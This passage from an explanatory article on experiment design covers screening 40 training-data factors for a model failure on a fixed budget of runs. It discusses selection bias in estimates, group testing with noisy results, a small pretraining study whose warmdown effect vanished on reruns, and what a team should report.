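Suppose the team assigns the 40 factors by coin toss and compares averages, which gives each estimate a standard error of 3.3 points. The team blames a factor only if its estimate reaches 10 points. Factor C's true effect is 6 points, so it passes only when random error adds at least 4. If the errors are normal, this happens in about 11% of experiments, and in those experiments C's estimate averages 11.6 points, nearly twice the true effect.

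More precise estimates reduce the problem but don't remove it. With a standard error of 1.6 points and a threshold of 4.9, C's estimated effect averages 6.7 points when it passes. A factor that really adds 2 points would rarely pass, but when it did, its estimate would average 5.6. A harmless factor that passed would appear to add at least 4.9.

The noise in new runs is independent of the noise that made C a suspect, so the estimate of C's effect from the new runs is right on average. The team should report that estimate by itself. Averaging it with an equally precise 11.6 from the search would give 8.8, still nearly 50% too large.

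Confirmation runs need new seeds, because a run with the same seed, data and hardware can reproduce the old result. They also need their own comparison runs without the suspected factor. If software or hardware has changed since the search, a comparison with old runs would mix the effect of that change with the factor's effect.

Using new prompts for the confirmation helps for a similar reason. If a factor's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, its average over 44 prompts, the number Wang and colleagues used, would typically be about 3 points away from its average over all prompts of the same kind (20/√44). Every run tested on those prompts shares this error, so more seeds don't reduce it. The team can write a second set of prompts before the search begins and keep it for the confirmation, which takes some effort but no training.

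### Repeated halving

Runs used for confirmation are unavailable for the search, so it helps to know how few runs a search could need. Group testing is the mathematical study of this question. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) traces the field to 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed a way to screen American soldiers for syphilis with fewer tests. A laboratory would mix blood from several soldiers and test the mixture. A negative result would clear the whole group, and only the members of a positive group would need individual tests.

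If there is just one cause, the best strategy is to halve the list repeatedly. The team starts with all 40 factors off and switches on 20 of them. If the failure appears, the cause is among those 20. If it doesn't, the cause is among the other 20, so a negative result is as useful as a positive one. The team then splits the remaining suspects again:

40 → 20 → 10 → 5 → 3 → 2 → 1

This takes six runs (log₂ 40, rounded up). Each run has to wait for the previous one, so together they take six times as long as they would in parallel.

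If there are several causes, the team can find one by halving, set it aside, check whether the remaining factors still produce the failure, and repeat if they do. For three causes among 40 factors, this takes at most 3 × 6 + 3 = 21 runs. Dorfman's method needs about as many runs but only two rounds. The team tests ten groups of four, then tests each member of the positive groups separately, which takes at most 10 + 12 = 22 runs. No method can guarantee finding all three causes in fewer than 14 yes-or-no tests, because there are 9,880 possible sets of three and 13 tests have only 8,192 possible combinations of results.

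Both methods would fit into 24 runs, but they assume that a test is positive whenever the group contains at least one cause. Halving can go badly wrong if two factors produce the failure only together. When a split separates them, neither half produces the failure. After a negative result for the half it tested, the team assumes that the other half contains the cause and searches it in vain. Testing both halves would reveal the problem but require an extra run per round.

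The savings also disappear when causes are common. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that, with noiseless tests, no strategy that must always be right can beat testing each item separately if at least 36.9% of the items are causes. For 40 factors, that means 15 or more causes.

### What noise does to halving

In the worked example, runs with every factor off have an average failure rate of 4%. If a single factor raised this to 28%, the team could set a cut-off at 16%. Both averages would be three standard deviations from the cut-off, and the chance that all six rounds gave the right answer would be about 99%. Halving therefore works very well when one factor accounts for almost the whole failure.

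If factor C were the only cause, the two averages would be 4% and 10%. With a cut-off at 7%, each run would give the wrong answer about 23% of the time, and all six rounds would be right in only 21% of experiments. A single mistake ruins the search, because the team discards the half that contains the cause and never tests it again. To get all six rounds right 95% of the time, the team would have to average the results of about 11 runs in each round, or 66 in total.

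A cleverer strategy can't avoid most of this cost. Suppose each test gives the wrong answer with probability ρ, whatever it contains. Aldridge and colleagues explain that a test then supplies at most

1 − h(ρ), where h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a noiseless test. This limit applies even if the team chooses each test after seeing the earlier results. At an error rate of 23%, it is only about 0.23 bits. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) gives the corresponding minimum number of tests for finding k causes among n items with an error probability of at most ε:

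(1 − ε) × k log₂(n/k) / (1 − h(ρ))

With a 10% error probability, the formula gives about 21 runs to find one cause among 40 factors, and about 44 to find three. The figure for three is somewhat high because factors A and B have larger effects than C, so tests that contain them are wrong less often. The team also knows each run's actual failure rate, and treating 8% and 25% alike as "positive" wastes information. But the formula gives a lower limit, and practical methods usually need more runs.

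One way to make halving more robust is never to discard a half completely. Teo and Scarlett (2021) do this in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search*. Their method divides the items into groups and decides by majority vote over repeated tests whether each group contains a cause. It then lines up the items of a positive group and tests whether the first i of them include a cause. These tests locate the first cause in the line, even when there are others further along. In their simulations, every item has a weight, and each result raises the weights on the side it supports, so a wrong result delays the search but doesn't end it.

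In simulations with 500 items, ten causes and a 5% error rate, this method needed substantially fewer tests on average than the best designs that fix all tests in advance. Mistakes often seemed to involve just one missed or wrongly blamed item. However, the number of tests varied between simulations, and Teo and Scarlett note that a hard limit on tests could reduce the advantage. A team with exactly 24 runs has such a limit, and its error rate for a factor like C is more than four times the 5% used in the simulations.

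Two or three rounds of search can be enough to benefit from earlier results. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) proves that this many can considerably improve on the best guarantees then known for designs fixed in advance. The first round finds most of the causes, and the later ones correct its mistakes. The gain is largest when there is little noise, so it may be modest for noisy safety scores.

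Han and colleagues run their experiments in rounds. After each round, they fit the lasso to all the runs so far, drop the factors with the smallest coefficients, and hold the strongest ones at a fixed setting from then on. In one simulated experiment with 80 factors, a first round of 40 runs identified two of the five active factors and eliminated 64 harmless ones. Another seven runs identified two more, and a final two runs identified the last. This is only one simulation, and Han and colleagues report that harmless factors often reach the final list when effects are weak. Each later fit also reuses the runs that first made a factor look important, so the later rounds refine the search but don't confirm its result.

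### A signal that disappeared

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) shows what separate confirmation can reveal. The experiments varied five training settings of small language models, each trained for a fixed number of minutes on one GPU. They measured loss on unseen text and did not test data factors or safety.

The pilot tested 16 of the 32 combinations with one seed at time limits of 2, 5 and 10 minutes. Chavarro Polania later repeated the 16 combinations at 5 and 10 minutes with five seeds at each limit, for 160 runs in total. The table shows how much the higher setting of each factor changed the loss. Positive numbers mean the higher setting made the model worse.

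| Factor | Pilot, 2 minutes, one seed | Reruns, 5 minutes, five seeds | Reruns, 10 minutes, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | +0.1847 | +0.0818 | +0.0346 |
| Depth | +0.1112 | +0.0568 | +0.0180 |
| Width | +0.1109 | +0.0441 | +0.0059 |
| Learning rate | −0.0597 | −0.0165 | −0.0045 |
| Warmdown | +0.0448 | +0.0054 | −0.0013 |

Warmdown is the share of training during which the learning rate falls. In the reruns, the other four factors still had detectable effects after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at each time limit, but warmdown did not. The 95% intervals for its effect were −0.0088 to +0.0196 at 5 minutes and −0.0052 to +0.0026 at 10 minutes.

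The pilot signal may have been luck, but the reruns also trained for longer, and every effect shrank with longer training. At 5 minutes, the other four effects were 28 to 51% of their pilot values. If warmdown had shrunk by similar proportions, its effect would have been between 0.012 and 0.023, and most of that range lies inside the interval. At 10 minutes, the same reasoning gives 0.002 to 0.008, most of which lies outside it. Luck therefore probably contributed to the pilot signal, but the study can't show how much. Chavarro Polania didn't repeat the full 2-minute screen with new seeds, which would have answered the question. A team that searches with short runs and confirms with long ones will have the same difficulty if a suspect's effect disappears.

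Repeats with the old seed are a poor check because they understate how much results vary between seeds. Chavarro Polania trained one of the worst combinations twice for 10 minutes with the pilot's seed, and the losses had a standard deviation of 0.0003. The five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.014, more than 40 times as large. Two runs give only a rough estimate, but the other same-seed repeats were also very close together.

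A follow-up experiment then kept the batch size low and varied the other four factors to look for interactions. The interactions it found were all smaller than the largest main effects. All 64 runs used the old fixed seed. At 10 minutes, the estimate for warmdown was −0.0028, with an interval of −0.0041 to −0.0015, which excludes zero. This interval is a third as wide as the one from five seeds, although it comes from fewer runs. Chavarro Polania warns that such intervals understate the uncertainty. A team that confirmed its suspects this way could have concluded that warmdown has a real, slightly beneficial effect.

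### Two plans for 24 runs

In the worked example, the team could divide its budget in either of the following ways.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 24 runs on 40 separate factors | 12 runs on ten groups of four factors |
| Standard error in the search | 1.6 points at best | 2.3 points |
| Confirmation | None | 12 runs, standard error 2.3 points |
| Result | A list of single factors, unconfirmed | The effect of a set of groups, confirmed |

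Under Plan A, the team uses a threshold of 4.9 points, which limits the chance of blaming any harmless factor to about 10%. With an ideal design, it would find all of A, B and C in about 72% of experiments. No 24-run design for 40 factors is ideal, so the real figure is lower. The team would train all the models in parallel and might get the right answer, but it would have no independent evidence for it and no repeated runs to measure the noise.

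Plan B resembles Dorfman's method. The team always switches the four factors in each group on or off together and assigns the ten groups to ten columns of a 12-run Plackett-Burman design. Woods and Lewis describe this approach as deliberately aliasing the factors in a group, so separating them takes further runs. Each group's effect has a standard error of 2 × 4/√12, or about 2.3 points.

Because a second stage follows, the team can use a lower threshold, say 4 points. If A, B and C are in different groups, the screen will flag all three groups about 77% of the time. It will also flag 0.3 of the seven harmless groups on average. If two causes share a group, which happens in about 22% of random groupings, their effects add, which makes the group easier to find.

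For the confirmation, the team trains six models on the full recipe and six on the same recipe with the suspected groups replaced by matched harmless data, all with new seeds. If the screen found the right groups, the averages will be about 28% and 4%. The difference of 24 points again has a standard error of 2.3 points. Because each recipe is repeated six times, these runs also provide a direct estimate of the noise, and a t-test gives a 95% interval of about 19 to 29 points. The team chose this single comparison in advance, so it needs no correction for multiple tests.

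The six runs without the suspected groups also show how much of the failure remains. If the screen missed C, their failure rate will average about 10% instead of 4%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The team can then tell that its repair is incomplete, if it knows roughly how low the rate should be.

If the effect really is 24 points, the comparison needs fewer than 12 runs, since four runs would give a standard error of 4 points, a sixth of the effect. The extra runs are useful in case the screen finds only a small effect. If the screen had found only C's group, 12 runs would still detect the 6-point effect about 74% of the time.

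The comparison tests the suspected groups together, so it would not reveal a harmless one among them. The team could instead vary the three groups separately in the 12 new runs, using three columns of the same Plackett-Burman design. Each group's effect would again have a standard error of 2.3 points, but the individual effects would be smaller than the combined effect. With a Bonferroni correction at a 10% rate, C's group would be detected only about two thirds of the time.

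Either version of Plan B usually ends with about 12 suspected factors, nine of them harmless. A later 16-run Plackett-Burman design could separate them, with a standard error of 2 points for each factor. So 24 runs are enough for an unconfirmed answer about single factors or a confirmed answer about groups, but not for a confirmed answer about single factors.

Plan B is the better choice when the team has to fix a model soon and can replace the suspected data cheaply. The team would replace some harmless data, but it would have good evidence that the repair works. Plan B is also safer when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, such as blaming the wrong supplier. If the team intends to blame a supplier, it should group data by supplier, because a result for a group that mixes suppliers couldn't support the accusation. In general, the team should group factors that it would replace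 together, and keep protective factors apart from harmful ones.

Plan A makes more sense if the team expects to train more models later, since those runs can serve as the confirmation. The same is true if the suspected data are too valuable to replace in groups of four, or if the aim is to form hypotheses about the cause rather than repair a particular model. If attribution scores have already shortened the list to ten factors, the team can use Plan B with one factor per column and get a confirmed answer about individual factors.

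### What to report

A reader can judge an investigation like this only if the team describes the search as well as its result. A report should state:

- which candidate factors the team considered, where the list came from, which ones it dropped before training, and what data replaced each factor when it was off
- which factors were on in each run, which stages of training the run repeated, and its failure rate, including runs that the team left out of the analysis
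- the seed and hardware of each run, the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe with different seeds, and how many repeats this figure is based on
- the threshold for blaming a factor, whether the team chose it before seeing the results, and how many factors and versions of the evaluation it tested
- which runs and prompts the team used only for confirmation, and the effect estimated from those runs alone
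- which effects the runs could not separate, such as factors in the same group, strongly correlated factors and aliased interactions

Chavarro Polania's paper does some of this well. It lists all 613 runs by stage and identifies those that used the old fixed seed, so readers can see which intervals to distrust. For Plan B, a suitable conclusion would be that replacing the 12 factors in three named groups lowered the failure rate by 24 points (95% interval 19 to 29) in 12 new runs with new seeds and prompts, and that the experiment can't show which of the 12 were responsible.
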